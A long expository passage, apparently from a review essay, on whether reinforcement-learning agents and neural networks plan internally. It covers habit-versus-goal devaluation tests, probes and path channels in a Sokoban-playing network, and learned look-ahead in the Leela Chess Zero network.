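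They also found that a simple decoder could read the agent's position from its memory, up to 50 to 100 steps into the past and the future. This is not strong evidence of planning either. An agent that represents its current position and follows regular loops carries information about where it will soon be, even if it never considers alternatives. The decoding stopped working when they removed the extra training on position. Without that training, agents did worse in large arenas, but their movement patterns looked much the same. The loops are therefore not evidence that an agent's memory encodes its position, and reward alone did not produce that encoding.

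### How slow training produces a fast learner

The foraging agent adapted to each new arena with its parameters frozen, so the adaptation did not come from further model-free training, which changes behaviour slowly.

Suppose an experimenter trains a network with memory on thousands of versions of the two-door maze. In each version, a coin toss decides which door leads to the room worth 10 and which to the room worth 4, and the agent makes ten trips before the next toss. An agent that always picks the same door averages 7 per trip, or 70 over ten trips. An agent that returns to a door after getting 10 and switches after getting 4 averages 97 over ten trips, because only its first trip is a guess. Model-free training therefore gradually favours a network that remembers the last door and its reward when it makes the next choice. Once the experimenter freezes the parameters, the agent can still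 change doors after a single trip that yields 4, because it learns through its memory. The training algorithm may have needed thousands of trips to produce this ability.

In *Learning to reinforcement learn* (2016), Wang and colleagues used meta-reinforcement learning to train a recurrent network on a version of the two-step task that rewards planning more than the original does. The training algorithm was model-free, but the trained network's choices were model-based by the standard analysis of common and rare transitions. They conclude that the learning procedure inside a network can differ starkly from the algorithm that trained it, and can exploit structure the training tasks share. *Been There, Done That* (2018) added a memory for particular past episodes to such a network. In a two-step task where cues referred back to earlier trials, the network showed the same pattern of learning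 as people.

The choices of Wang and colleagues' network, like those of Akam and colleagues' simulated agents, don't establish that it predicts where each option leads. Transition revaluation, which changes where the options lead, would be a stronger test, but if the network had already encountered such changes in training, it might have learned a routine for those too.

Researchers have also given the two-step task to language models by describing each trial in text. *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3* (2022) concludes from GPT-3's choices that this early OpenAI model takes a deliberate, model-based approach. *CogBench* (2024) turns the same kind of choices into a score for "model-basedness". Despite its name, the score measures how choices follow earlier outcomes, not the mechanism that produces them, so it has the same weakness as the analysis of Wang and colleagues' network.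 Another problem is that a language model's training text may include descriptions of the task and of how people respond to it.

### Habits and goals in one agent

Behaviour is easier to interpret when an agent's designers have built in both a habit and a search, because they know which one produced an action. Han, Doya and colleagues (2024), in *Synergizing habits and goals with variational Bayes*, simulated a robot of this kind in a T-shaped maze with an exit at the end of each arm. The robot has a camera that sees in all directions. It receives a reward for reaching an exit and a small penalty for hitting a wall.

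Each movement depends on four numbers that Han and colleagues call the agent's intention, though the word has none of the philosophical meanings discussed earlier. The habitual intention comes from a single run of a network on what the robot sees and remembers. For the goal-directed intention, the agent starts with a picture of what it should see in the future. It then adjusts the four numbers repeatedly to minimise

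prediction error + difference from the habitual intention

The prediction error is small when the agent's world model accurately predicts both the goal picture and the current view. The other term keeps the search close to movements the agent already makes well. A single policy network turns either intention into a movement, so both use the same motor skills.

Both intentions are probability distributions, and the agent combines them according to how certain each one is:

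*z* = (*z*ₕ/σₕ² + *z*g/σg²) / (1/σₕ² + 1/σg²)

Here *z*ₕ and *z*g are the habitual and goal-directed intentions, and σₕ and σg are their standard deviations. In an invented example with one number instead of four, −1 means left and +1 means right. The habit favours left and the goal is on the right. If σₕ is 2 and σg is 1, the result is 0.6, and the robot goes right. If practice reduces σₕ to 0.5, the result is −0.6, and the robot goes left although its goal hasn't changed.

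In the simulations, the habit became certain faster than the goal-directed intention, so it gained influence with training. Familiar actions also need less computation, because the agent stops searching once the combined intention is certain enough.

To test whether the agent could reach goals it had not trained on, Han and colleagues made both exits equally rewarding, so that it learned to use both. They then froze the network and gave it new goals, such as reaching the place shown in a picture, seeing as much red as possible or avoiding blue. *Habits and Goals in Synergy* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2023) reports that an earlier version, which predicted up to 16 steps ahead, succeeded on 97.9% of trials with a picture and on 97.4% to 100% with colour goals.

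The colour goals were less demanding than they sound, because the agent only had to choose the correct exit from two that it already used. The picture goals are better evidence of flexible planning, because in the 2024 version they included a place partway through the maze where the agent had never earned a reward. Han and colleagues acknowledge that the agent may still be unable to reach places where its habits never take it.

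### Devaluing an agent's reward

Han and colleagues also ran a devaluation test. They trained agents for between 40,000 and 320,000 steps, with a reward of 1,000 at the left exit and 500 at the right. The experimenters then reduced the left reward to zero and replaced the goal picture with one of the right exit. For each length of training, they recorded the first two trips of 50 agents. Agents trained for 40,000 or 80,000 steps chose the right exit significantly more often than before. The change was less obvious after 160,000 or 320,000 steps. Some agents first headed left and then turned towards the right.

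This matches the classic result in rats, where devaluation had less effect after long training. But the experimenters gave the agent its new goal directly, so it did not have to work out that the left exit was no longer worth visiting. So the test measured whether a habit could override a goal that the agent already had. The test also depended on the agent having separate systems for habit and search, which most trained networks don't have.

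Agents trained for longer also took longer to relearn the task, only partly because of habit. After the reward changed, their habitual intention became more uncertain and they relied more on the search, which was also slow to adapt. Slow relearning is therefore not a reliable sign of a strong habit, even in an agent that has one.

Schulz and Scheuber (2026), in *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?*, describe a devaluation experiment that could use a language-model agent, but they have not run it. Two identical copies of the agent learn to respond to cues for rewards, one training briefly and the other for much longer. The experimenter then either tells both copies that an outcome is now worthless or silently sets its reward to zero in a separate phase. Finally, the experimenter tests both copies without feedback, as in the rat experiments.

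Suppose a language model agent has learned to press a button for blue tokens, and the experimenter tells it that blue tokens are now worthless. If it stops pressing, it may have connected this news with what it learned about the button. But it may also have taken the message as a hint to stop, or imitated published accounts of how people respond to such news, since its training text contains many descriptions of similar changes.

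A silent change removes the description, but an agent that keeps pressing may not have registered that the tokens are worthless. The experimenter could check by offering it a choice between blue tokens and something else. As in the maze, the separate phase should also deliver the tokens without the button, to rule out ordinary learning.

Schulz and Scheuber propose to reduce the problem of training text by asking language models from other developers to predict a test's result beforehand. If the models predict it correctly, the result can't show whether the agent has a habit or is merely reproducing what the literature says about habits. Schulz and Scheuber tried this on a published experiment in which GPT-4's score on an anxiety questionnaire rose after it read about traumatic events and fell after it read a relaxation text. Three models from other developers predicted the direction and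 size of both changes. For an agent whose training changed its parameters, they also suggest comparing it with an untrained copy that only reads a description of the training history.

They also want to test whether the agent still represents which response earns which outcome, because an agent that lacks this knowledge can look habitual. If insensitivity to devaluation comes from a strong habit, it should appear only after long training and the knowledge should be intact. If it comes from weak goal-directed control, the knowledge should be impaired, and short training should produce about as much insensitivity as long training.

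They expect language models to predict some of these patterns from text about habits, so their design relies most on an intervention. The experimenter would switch off the pathway from cue to response and check whether the agent becomes sensitive to devaluation again. This intervention is possible only in an agent whose habit and goal-directed components can be separated, as they could be in Han and colleagues' robot but probably not in a typical language model.

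### Many mechanisms for the same behaviour

Schulz and Scheuber note that devaluation tasks are simple, and that agents can solve a simple task in many ways. In the two-door maze, an agent has only two choices, so different mechanisms can lead to the same one. Repeating the test with different changes helps to exclude luck, since an agent that guesses has only a 1 in 1,024 chance of getting ten independent changes right. But more tests of the same kind won't rule out a learned rule that happens to cover all of them.

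Success on a harder task rules out more explanations of an agent's behaviour. Taufeeque and colleagues trained their Sokoban agent on 900,000 levels and tested it on others, so a table of memorised positions could not account for its success. But a hard task also lets an agent mix methods. It might plan the pushes that could make a level unsolvable and use simple rules for the rest, and its success rate would not distinguish between the two.

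A good test must also differ from anything in training. An experimenter who generated every maze can ensure this, but it is much harder to know what a language model's training text contained. Rewording a published task or inventing a new one makes recall less likely, but the model may still be applying a more general rule it learned from similar material.

Response times provide some evidence about people but little about most networks. A DRC with three layers and three repeats performs the same nine layers of computation before an obvious move as before a difficult one. It can get more time only by making extra moves, and Taufeeque and colleagues found that it sometimes walks in circles before a push that it can't undo. The delay could give an agent that searches time to compare routes, or an agent that relies on heuristics time to finish processing the board.

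## Inside a network that plays Sokoban

Extra thinking time helps the DRC network solve Sokoban levels. The network might use that time to compare possible routes or just to finish processing the board, and its scores fit both explanations. Researchers have examined its memory and weights to find out which it does.

### The puzzle and the network

A standard level has a playable area of 8 by 8 squares, with walls, four boxes and four targets. When the agent steps into a box, it pushes the box one square forward. If a wall or another box is in the way, nothing moves. The agent earns 1 for pushing a box onto a target, loses 1 for pushing one off, and earns 10 when all four boxes are in place. It also loses a small amount for each step.

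Some pushes earn a reward but make the level unsolvable. Suppose one box stands beside a target at the entrance to a corridor, and another box and target are at the far end. Pushing the near box onto its target earns 1 immediately, but it blocks the corridor, so the agent can never reach the other box or earn the 10. It has to push the near box out of the way first.

The network's input records what is on each square. An encoder converts this into 32 numbers per square and passes them to three layers. Each layer has its own memory, which also holds 32 numbers per square. The memory has the same layout as the board and is divided into 32 channels, each holding one number per square. To update a number, a layer combines numbers from that square and its eight neighbours using a small grid of learned weights, called a kernel. It applies the same kernel at every square.

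In each of the three rounds before a move, the layers run in order. The third layer's output feeds back into the first layer in the next round, and each layer also receives a summary of the whole board. After the third round, a final stage scores each action. The network has no built-in world model, so if it predicts what its pushes will do, it learned to do so from reward.

### Three conditions for planning

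*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, by Thomas Bush and colleagues, studies an agent with this architecture that trained for 250 million moves and solves 97.3% of unseen levels. Definitions of planning in reinforcement learning often require an explicit world model, which would exclude this agent from the start. Bush and colleagues drop that requirement and say that an agent plans if it meets three conditions:

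- it forms plans, meaning sequences of possible future actions;
- it evaluates them by predicting their consequences;
- the plans influence what it does.

An agent could meet some of these conditions without planning. A network might contain an accurate forecast of its own moves that has no effect on them, or it might follow a route without checking whether the route works.

### Reading future moves from memory

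What happens on a Sokoban square depends mostly on its neighbours, so Bush and colleagues guessed that the network would store a plan square by square. For each square, they looked for the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. The possible values for each were up, down, left, right and never.

The researchers ran the trained agent on 3,000 levels and recorded its memory and its later moves. They then trained probes, small classifiers that read information from a network's internal activity. Each probe received only the 32 numbers for one square in one layer and scored each possible answer with a weighted sum of them. For comparison, they trained the same type of probe on the board itself.

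The correct label for most squares is "never", so a probe that always predicted "never" would be right most of the time. Bush and colleagues therefore used the F1 score, which for "up" combines the share of the probe's "up" predictions that are correct with the share of true "up" squares it finds. A perfect score is 1. In the second layer, the probes scored between 0.91 and 0.93 for the four directions of box pushes, and about 0.82 for the agent's own steps. For box pushes, the comparison probes scored 0.31 for "right" and zero for the other directions. Adding the eight neighbouring squares to their input raised their scores only to about 0.4.

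This comparison is not very demanding, since a probe given only one square of the board has little information about where a box will go. It shows that the network has computed something about the route and stored it at the relevant squares, but not how the network computed it. The puzzle has no randomness, and the trained agent always takes its highest-scoring action, so the current board and memory already determine all its future moves. A network with good rules of thumb for choosing routes might store the same information.

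Bush and colleagues also looked for a plan stored as a list of moves, such as "left, left, up, right". They trained larger probes on a whole layer's memory to predict the agent's action one to ten steps ahead, but these did only a little better than probes trained on the board. If the network has a plan, it is more like a map with arrows on it than a list of moves, though a list might exist in a form that such simple probes can't read.

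### How the plan changes before a move

When Bush and colleagues drew the probes' outputs on the board as arrows, the arrows usually formed connected paths from boxes to targets. In some levels, the first path went through a corridor where the agent could not get behind the box to push it. After a few more rounds of computation, the arrows followed a longer route that worked. In other levels, two boxes initially had paths to the same target, and one path then changed to lead to a different target. These changes are the main evidence that the network evaluates its plans. Bush and colleagues designed these levels to make the plans easy to see, so the examples show that such corrections happen but not how often.

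Bush and colleagues also made the agent stay still for the first five steps of 1,000 levels, which gave it 15 extra rounds of computation. The probes' predictions became more accurate over these rounds. Accuracy here measures how well the predictions match the agent's later behaviour, not how good the plan is, so it would also rise if the agent gradually settled on a hopeless route.

A test with blocked corridors gives better evidence that the plans themselves improve. Bush and colleagues built levels like the corridor example above, with corridors 2, 6, 10 or 14 squares long. The agent solved at least half of the levels with the shortest corridors without extra time, but needed two extra steps to solve at least half of those with 10-square corridors, and three for 14-square corridors. With the longest corridors, the arrows gradually extended from the far box back towards the entrance. When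 they reached it, the planned push of the near box changed, and the agent moved that box aside.

Any network that passes information between neighbouring squares needs longer when the corridor is longer, so the extra time alone does not show that this network is searching. But the information moving along this corridor was a path that the agent later walked. In this network, spreading information across the board and searching backwards may be the same process.

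Bush and colleagues also changed some levels after the agent had started. In five examples, they added a wall across a box's planned route, and each time the arrows shifted to another route. This is similar to transition revaluation, since the agent has to respond to a change in what its pushes lead to. When they instead removed a wall to open a shorter route, the arrows changed in three of five examples. Bush and colleagues suggest the network may treat some routes as complete and stop searching for alternatives.

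### Rewriting the plan

Bush and colleagues tested whether the arrows affect behaviour by changing them. They designed two types of level, 25 of each, then rotated and mirrored them to make 200 of each. In one type, the agent could walk to the boxes by a short or a long route. In the other, it could push one of the boxes to a target by a short or a long route. When the arrows were left unchanged, the agent took the shorter route.

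A trained probe has a list of 32 weights for each answer, and adding these weights to the memory at a square should make the network represent that answer there:

*g*′ = *g* + *w*

Here *g* is the network's memory at the square and *w* is the probe's weights for the chosen answer. Bush and colleagues added the weights for "never" along the short route, and the weights for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. They counted a success only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they repeated the procedure with random weights of about the same overall size.

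| Layer changed | Longer walk, trained probe | Longer walk, random weights | Longer push, trained probe | Longer push, random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The results for longer pushes are much less convincing in the first layer than in the third. The random weights also succeeded surprisingly often, and their success rate for walks varied enormously between random sets. Perhaps any strong disturbance along the short route can drive the agent off it. When Bush and colleagues left the short route alone and changed only the start of the long one, the method worked less well, especially for walks, so part of the effect comes from closing off the short route.

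A further experiment avoids this problem. Bush and colleagues used 200 levels that the agent could not solve without extra time. Each has a corridor that the agent must not block. They added an arrow at the corridor's entrance to represent the agent stepping in. When they added it in the second layer, the agent solved many of these levels. The arrow contained no instruction about the box, but the agent pushed the box aside instead of onto the nearby target. This is hard to explain if the added weights only trigger a particular movement. It suggests the network checks whether one part of a plan conflicts with another.

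### Channels that store future moves

Probes can show that information is present without showing which parts of the network use it. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) traced the plan to the weights of a separately trained network with the same architecture. The researchers could read much of the plan from single channels, without a probe. In a "push right" channel, for example, a high number at a square means that a box there will move right.

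They inspected all 96 channels across the three layers and classified 59 as path channels. Of these, 20 track the future paths of boxes, 10 track the agent's path, and 29 combine several directions. The other 37 include channels for targets and for the agent's next action, as well as 21 with no clear meaning.

To test this classification, Taufeeque and colleagues erased what the path channels had stored from earlier computation and let the network recalculate their values from the current board. This reduced the solve rate on medium-difficulty levels by 57.6%, while doing the same to the 37 other channels reduced it by 10.5%. Because there were more path channels, they also erased a random 37 of them, which reduced the solve rate by 41.3%, about four times the drop from erasing the 37 other channels. This suggests that the agent relies on routes it has already worked out.

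Overwriting the box and agent channels made the network take a chosen alternative action in 88.1% of cases. Overwriting four channels that hold only the next action worked in 99.7% of cases, but this is weaker evidence of planning because these channels come just before the output.

Some path channels represent moves in roughly the next ten steps, and others represent later moves. When two boxes have to cross the same square in different directions, a long-term channel stores the second push until the first has happened, and then the information moves to a short-term channel. The map of arrows therefore includes some information about order, although Bush and colleagues found no list of future actions.

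### One plan from start to finish

In one of Taufeeque and colleagues' examples, a box has to move down and to the right to reach a target. Going down first and going right first are equally good.

When the board appears, the encoder activates the "push down" and "push right" channels near the box and near the target. Kernels then extend these activations into paths. If the "push right" channel has a high number at one square, a kernel raises the number at the next square to the right, where the box would be after the push. Other kernels extend paths backwards from the target by raising the numbers at squares from which a push would bring the box closer. A third set lets a path turn, for example by passing activity from "push down" to "push right". The turning kernels have smaller weights, so paths tend to continue straight where they can.

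The paths from the box and the target grow towards each other until they meet. The kernels would otherwise extend the paths through walls and past the target, so the network adds negative numbers at those squares to stop them.

The "push down" and "push right" channels are at first about equally active at the box's square. Each channel strengthens itself and weakens the other. "Push down" strengthens itself slightly more, so it dominates by the end of the computation before the second move, and the alternative route fades. When Taufeeque and colleagues cut the connections between the two channels, both routes stayed active.

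The agent has to stand above the box to push it down. Channels for the agent's movements therefore copy the box's path one square higher and find a route from the agent to the box. Other channels pick out the move at the agent's current square and spread it across the whole board, where the final stage reads it. After the agent moves, the new picture of the board cancels the part of the plan that the agent has just carried out.

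Negative numbers also let the network abandon a bad path. In a larger level, a path growing backwards from the target went straight on at a junction, turned a corner and hit a wall. The negative number at the wall spread back along the path and weakened it as far as the junction. The network then switched to another direction there, which led to a solution. When Taufeeque and colleagues forced the number at the wall to be positive, the network kept the bad path and planned to push the box through the wall.

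They repeated this on 512 levels, looking at places where part of a plan had faded next to a negative number. Making the number positive prevented the fading in 85.1% of cases in long-term channels, but only 48.9% in short-term channels. They think this is because negative numbers in short-term channels have other uses, such as choosing between directions.

Understanding the kernels also allowed the researchers to correct a failure. The network could solve zigzag levels up to 15 by 15 squares, but not larger ones, because the path's activity faded as the path grew longer. Multiplying the relevant weights by 1.2 let the network solve levels up to 25 by 25. A larger increase could make the plan get stuck in a loop.

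### A plan or a rule that resembles search?

Before the agent pushes the boxes, the network stores information about where they will go, and changing this information changes what the agent does. It seems reasonable to call this a plan, though not an explicit one.

Each kernel is a fixed rule about neighbouring squares, so the objection that these are just learned rules is partly right. But every step of an ordinary search program also follows a fixed rule, so the network could still be searching. A heuristic such as "never push a box into an empty corner" goes directly from the board to a choice. Unlike that heuristic or the lookup table in the two-door maze, the kernels build up possible routes, including some that the agent never takes, and remove those that fail.

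The network has also learned part of a world model, since its kernels encode how each push changes a box's position. Ashton and Franklin's description of a model-free agent that looks up its actions therefore doesn't fit this network.

It is more debatable whether the network evaluates its plans. Taufeeque and colleagues gave it a level with two routes, one 13 squares long and the other 7, and started it with part of each already in its memory. The network chose the longer route when both were two squares from completion, but the shorter one when the longer had three squares to go and the shorter had two. It normally prefers short routes because they connect sooner, and it does not appear to compare total lengths, even though the training reward penalized every step.

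There is fairly good evidence that this mechanism evaluates plans, in the sense that it predicts whether a route will get a box to a target and rejects routes that won't. It falls short of estimating how much reward each option will earn and taking the best, but checking whether routes work seems sufficient here, because most of the reward in Sokoban depends on getting the boxes onto the targets.

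Taufeeque and colleagues call the network a mesa-optimizer, a term for a trained system that pursues a goal through its own internal reasoning. They compare the activity in the path channels to a value function because it helps the network choose between actions, but they acknowledge that it doesn't record the length of a path. The network searches for ways to connect boxes to targets, which is a much narrower finding than "mesa-optimizer" may suggest.

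The plan has some of the stability that Bratman requires of an intention. It persists from one move to the next, and the network searches for another route when a wall blocks the old one. The network also sometimes keeps to the old route when a shorter one opens up, though this could just be a failure to update the plan.

Planning may not explain everything the agent does. Taufeeque and colleagues can't yet explain how it decides when to stop pushing one box and start on another. Slightly moving an obstacle or the agent can also change the plan for no apparent reason. The agent could be searching for routes while using simpler rules to choose which box to move.

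### How much depends on the grid

This mechanism suits Sokoban unusually well. The network's memory has a place for every square of the board, and a kernel can move information to a neighbouring square as a push moves a box. The search also has obvious starting points: boxes for searching forwards and targets for searching backwards. A network controlling a robot arm has no such correspondence between its memory and its task.

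Bush and colleagues examined how much the result depends on repeating the layers. One network had a single layer that ran nine times before each move, and the other had nine layers that each ran once, but both had memory. Each network stored readable information about future pushes, and altering that information changed its behaviour.

Bush and colleagues then tested a residual network with 24 blocks, no memory and no repeated rounds. Probes for box pushes became more accurate up to about the tenth block, while those for the agent's own steps improved until about the sixteenth. This suggests that the network first works out where the boxes should go and then how the agent should move. By the tenth block, the arrows formed a successful plan in two of the four levels they drew. Interventions were very successful in the first block, although the probes there were less accurate than those in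 later blocks. For these interventions, they had to multiply the added weights by four.

These preliminary results indicate that a network may not need memory to form plans of this kind, because it could build one from scratch in a single pass before each move. But the experiment kept the grid when it removed the recurrence, since the residual network still had 32 numbers for every square of the board.

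The second game, Mini PacMan, has a similar limitation. An agent collects food in a randomly generated maze while ghosts chase it, and Bush and colleagues report preliminary evidence from probes that a DRC agent plans there too. The ghosts make the game quite different from Sokoban, but it is also played on a grid by an agent with the same type of architecture. Bush and colleagues say they have not answered whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

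### Replication

Taufeeque and colleagues' study is the closest thing to a replication of Bush and colleagues' findings. They applied a different method to a separately trained network and also found paths growing forwards from boxes and backwards from targets. An automated search found similar path channels and kernels in four more networks trained from different random starting points. However, Adrià Garriga-Alonso is an author of both papers, so the two groups are not fully independent, and all five networks have the same architecture.

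*Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (Du and Chung, 2026) uses the Sokoban result to test whether AI agents can do research. Du and Chung gave a group of language-model agents the puzzle, a trained agent, and the question of whether a model-free agent forms internal plans. The language-model agents had no internet access and did not receive the original findings. Du and Chung had divided these findings into 11 parts, and they counted how many the reports recovered.

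On average, the reports recovered 8.33 of the 11. The agents were better at finding information about future moves than at explaining how plans form or at changing them, and they missed that the network searches in both directions. Du and Chung scored the reports by their agreement with Bush and colleagues' paper, so the experiment treats the original findings as correct. Stephen Chung is an author of both papers.

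The agents ran their own experiments, so the recovered findings give some support to the original analysis. The 2025 paper might have been in the language models' training data, but recall seems unlikely to explain the whole result, because two other research systems using the same kinds of models recovered less than a fifth of the findings. An independent replication would need a group with no shared authors to train its own networks, preferably with an architecture that isn't already shaped like the board.

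## Inside networks that answer in one pass: chess and language

The Sokoban networks learned to plan from reward, and most had several rounds of computation for planning. The neural network in Leela Chess Zero (Leela), a free chess program, learned by copying the results of a search and can choose a move in a single pass through its layers.

### Learning from a search

In a normal game, Leela combines its network with Monte Carlo tree search. The network has two main outputs for any position: a policy, which gives each legal move a probability, and a value, which estimates the chances of a win, a draw and a loss. The search repeatedly follows a line of moves until it reaches a position it has not yet examined, which the network then evaluates. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2026), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, give the rule that decides which move *a* the search follows from a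 position *s*. It takes the move with the highest score:

*Q*(*s*, *a*) + *c* × *P*(*s*, *a*) × √(visits to all moves from *s*) / (1 + *N*(*s*, *a*))

Here *Q* is the average value of the positions already examined after the move, *P* is the policy's probability for it, *N* is the number of times the search has followed it, and *c* sets the balance between the two terms. The first term favours moves that have led to good positions, and the second favours moves that the policy rates highly but the search has rarely tried. When the search ends, Leela plays the move the search has followed most often.

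The visit counts also serve as training data for the policy. Suppose a search visits a knight move 600 times, a rook move 150 times and all other moves 50 times. The policy's targets for this position are then 75%, about 19% and about 6%. Training adjusts the network to reduce

−Σ (share of visits to *a*) × log *P*(*s*, *a*)

which is smallest when the policy's probabilities equal the shares. Normally the training games come from Leela playing against itself. The network that researchers have studied most closely learned from the searches of an earlier Leela network, according to Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*.

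After training, the policy can play without a search program. A bot on the chess website Lichess that used only the policy of a slightly smaller Leela network reached a rating above 2600, below the best human players but far above most amateurs. Such play is amortised planning, so its strength and speed are not evidence that the network searches when it chooses a move.

The network also cannot simply have memorised the searches, because chess games soon reach positions that nobody has played before. It must have learned something more general. It might recognise useful patterns, such as a knight attacking two pieces at once, or it might work out what will happen after a move. The visit counts specify which moves the network should prefer but not how it should find them, so training could produce either ability.

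### Traces of later moves

Jenner and colleagues looked for signs of the second possibility. They count each player's turn as one move, so the "third move" is the player's next move after the opponent's reply. In one of their puzzles, White moves a knight to g6, a black pawn captures it, and White moves a rook to h4, giving checkmate. Without the rook move, the knight move would only lose a knight.

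They started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles and kept about 22,500 that Leela solved but a much smaller network did not. They also required the opponent's reply to be fairly obvious, so that each puzzle had one clear continuation.

Leela's network is a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. It keeps a separate list of numbers for each of the 64 squares and updates these lists in 15 layers. Each layer has 24 attention heads, which carry information between squares. At the end, the network scores a move using only the lists for the square where the piece starts and the square where it lands. Jenner and colleagues guessed that the network might also store information about later moves in the lists for the squares those moves involve.

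Their first test, activation patching, replaces the numbers for one square in one layer with those from a slightly different position, such as one with an extra pawn. Jenner and colleagues chose changes that strongly affected Leela's choice of move but barely affected the small network's, since a simple rule would probably miss them. They then measured how far the log odds of the right move fell. The log odds are the logarithm of the ratio of that move's probability to the total probability of all other moves.

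In layer 10, patching the square where the third move lands reduced the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. The most influential other square in each puzzle had an average effect of only 0.55, excluding the square where the first move lands and the square that differed between the two positions.

The second test examined how this information reaches the first move. One attention head in layer 12 often carries information from the third move's landing square to the first move's. A head has 4,096 entries, one for every pair of squares. Jenner and colleagues set only the entry for this pair to zero, and in more than 10% of the puzzles the log odds of the right move fell by more than 1.5. Setting the other 4,095 entries to zero had much less effect.

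They also found 22 heads that follow the movements of knights, 27 for bishops and 29 for rooks. When the third move was a rook move, they stopped the rook heads from carrying information out of the square where the rook would land. They did the same for knights and bishops, using puzzles that continued beyond the third move. This reduced the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60% of the puzzles. Blocking the heads for other pieces had little effect.

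Jenner and colleagues trained a probe to predict the third move's landing square, given the first move's. The probe was right 92% of the time using activity after layer 12, compared with 15% for a probe trained on a network with random weights.

Pattern recognition could explain some of these results. A chess player can recognise a mating pattern at a glance, including the square where the mating piece will land. A network that recognised such patterns would also need information from that square, and a probe could read the square from its activity. The result for the piece heads is harder to explain this way, because the network's choice depended on what a piece could do from a square it had not yet reached. That looks more like working out the consequences of a move.

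The selection of puzzles limits how far the result applies. Jenner and colleagues chose difficult positions that Leela solved, and they do not claim that it looks ahead in every position. In 83% of the selected puzzles, compared with 47% of the original ones, the first two moves land on the same square, usually because the opponent captures a sacrificed piece. The effects were weaker in the other 17% of selected puzzles, where the single attention entry mattered less than the other 4,095 combined.

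### More moves and alternative lines

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, applied the same methods to longer puzzles and found information about moves up to the seventh, counting both players' moves and starting with the one the network is choosing. The evidence is weaker for later moves. Patching the seventh move's square had a small effect, and a probe for this square did only slightly better than one trained on a random network.

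The results also varied greatly with the type of position. Cruz sorted the puzzles by which of the three moves landed on the same square. The layer-12 head that Jenner and colleagues identified was most important when the opponent captured the piece that had just moved and the player then moved somewhere else. When all three moves landed on different squares, no single head had a strong effect. Jenner and colleagues' head mattered more in lines that ended in checkmate, and another layer-12 head mattered more in the other lines.

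The sequence of a move, a capture on the same square and a move elsewhere can also occur later in a line. Cruz found that the network processed this sequence similarly at moves one to three and three to five, with weaker evidence for moves five to seven. This suggests that the network can reuse a mechanism at different distances. But Cruz says the experiments cannot settle whether the network truly plans or matches patterns in a sophisticated way.

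Decision-time planning involves comparing possible courses of action as well as looking ahead along one line. To test whether the network compares lines, Cruz selected puzzles in which it gave each of two first moves a probability of at least 30%, and each move had its own likely continuation. Patching the square of the third move in one line often made the network more likely to choose the first move of the other, as one would expect if the later moves in both lines affected the choice.

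Only about 600 of more than four million puzzles met the conditions, and the groups that Cruz analysed contained between 36 and 111 puzzles. The network may compare a few familiar continuations without doing anything like Leela's external search, which can examine thousands of positions before a move.

### Right moves that the network discards

Sandmann and colleagues studied the same network's failures. After each layer, they switched off everything the later layers would add and passed the result to the final stage that scores moves. This showed which move the network would choose if it stopped at that layer.

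The choices improved with depth, though not smoothly. In one puzzle that the network solved, it first favoured queen moves, then captures, then a check that loses the queen, then a quiet rook move, and only at the end the winning knight sacrifice. In other puzzles, which Sandmann and colleagues call "forgotten puzzles", the network ranked the right move first in a middle layer but then ranked it lower.

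Using conditions like those of Jenner and colleagues, they found 8,648 such puzzles, compared with 23,601 that the network solved. They also required the network to give more than 50% probability to each of the player's later winning moves once the earlier ones had been played, so it could finish the winning line if someone else made the first move. Of these puzzles, 45.6% ended in checkmate, and about half of those took the player only two moves.

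Sandmann and colleagues then repeated the three tests of look-ahead. The square of the third move again had an unusually large effect. Removing the single attention entry in layer 12 again reduced the log odds of the right move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. Probes found the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in solved puzzles. The causal effects were somewhat smaller than in solved puzzles, but the network's final output gave the right move a lower probability to begin with, so that probability had less room to fall.

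A middle layer might pick the right move without looking ahead, just because the move is aggressive. The early and middle layers tend to favour aggressive moves, and 98.3% of the solutions begin with a capture, a check or a sacrifice.

To check this, Sandmann and colleagues took 2,068 puzzles in which patching had shown look-ahead and the right move still ranked first in the second-to-last layer. Removing the single attention entry cost the move its first place in 29.9% of them, compared with 5.8% for removing the strongest other entry in the same head. Removing the original entry together with the corresponding entry in a head in layer 13 raised the figure to 44.4%. Information about later moves can take other routes, so 29.9% and 44.4% are minimums. They show that look-ahead produced many of the discarded solutions, but not that it produced most of them.

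### A preference for safe play

In the forgotten puzzles, 87.3% of the solutions involve a sacrifice, but the network chose a quiet move instead in 68.3% of cases. Sandmann and colleagues suspected that it had learned a general preference for safe moves. They measured this with terms from an older version of Stockfish, another chess program, which scores features of a position such as the safety of each king. For each layer, they calculated

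Σ *P*(move) × (change in the feature after the move)

If a layer gave 80% probability to a move that raised king safety by 10 points and 20% to one that lowered it by 30, the average change in king safety, weighted by probability, would be 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2 points. Early and middle layers favoured threats against the opponent. Later layers put more weight on protecting the player's own king and reducing the opponent's threats.

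A change in preferences between layers does not prove that they caused the wrong choice, so Sandmann and colleagues altered them. They found the direction in the network's activity that most increased its tendency to reduce the opponent's threats, and pushed the activity the opposite way:

*h*′ = *h* − 0.5 × *m* × *v*

Here *h* is the activity after the second-to-last layer, *v* is the direction scaled to length 1, and *m* is the average size of the activity in that layer. They calculated the direction from ordinary games and chose the strength on a separate set of 10,000 puzzles. With this change, the network solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles.

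With the change, the network also solved 519 more puzzles in the separate set and failed 129 that it had solved before. Random directions had much smaller effects. But the changed network also solved 34.4% of the puzzles in that set that no layer had solved before, and in those cases the change cannot have restored a solution that a later layer had overridden. Making the network less cautious probably helps with puzzles in general, because their solutions are often sacrifices. Some of the 71.7% may also come from this general effect.

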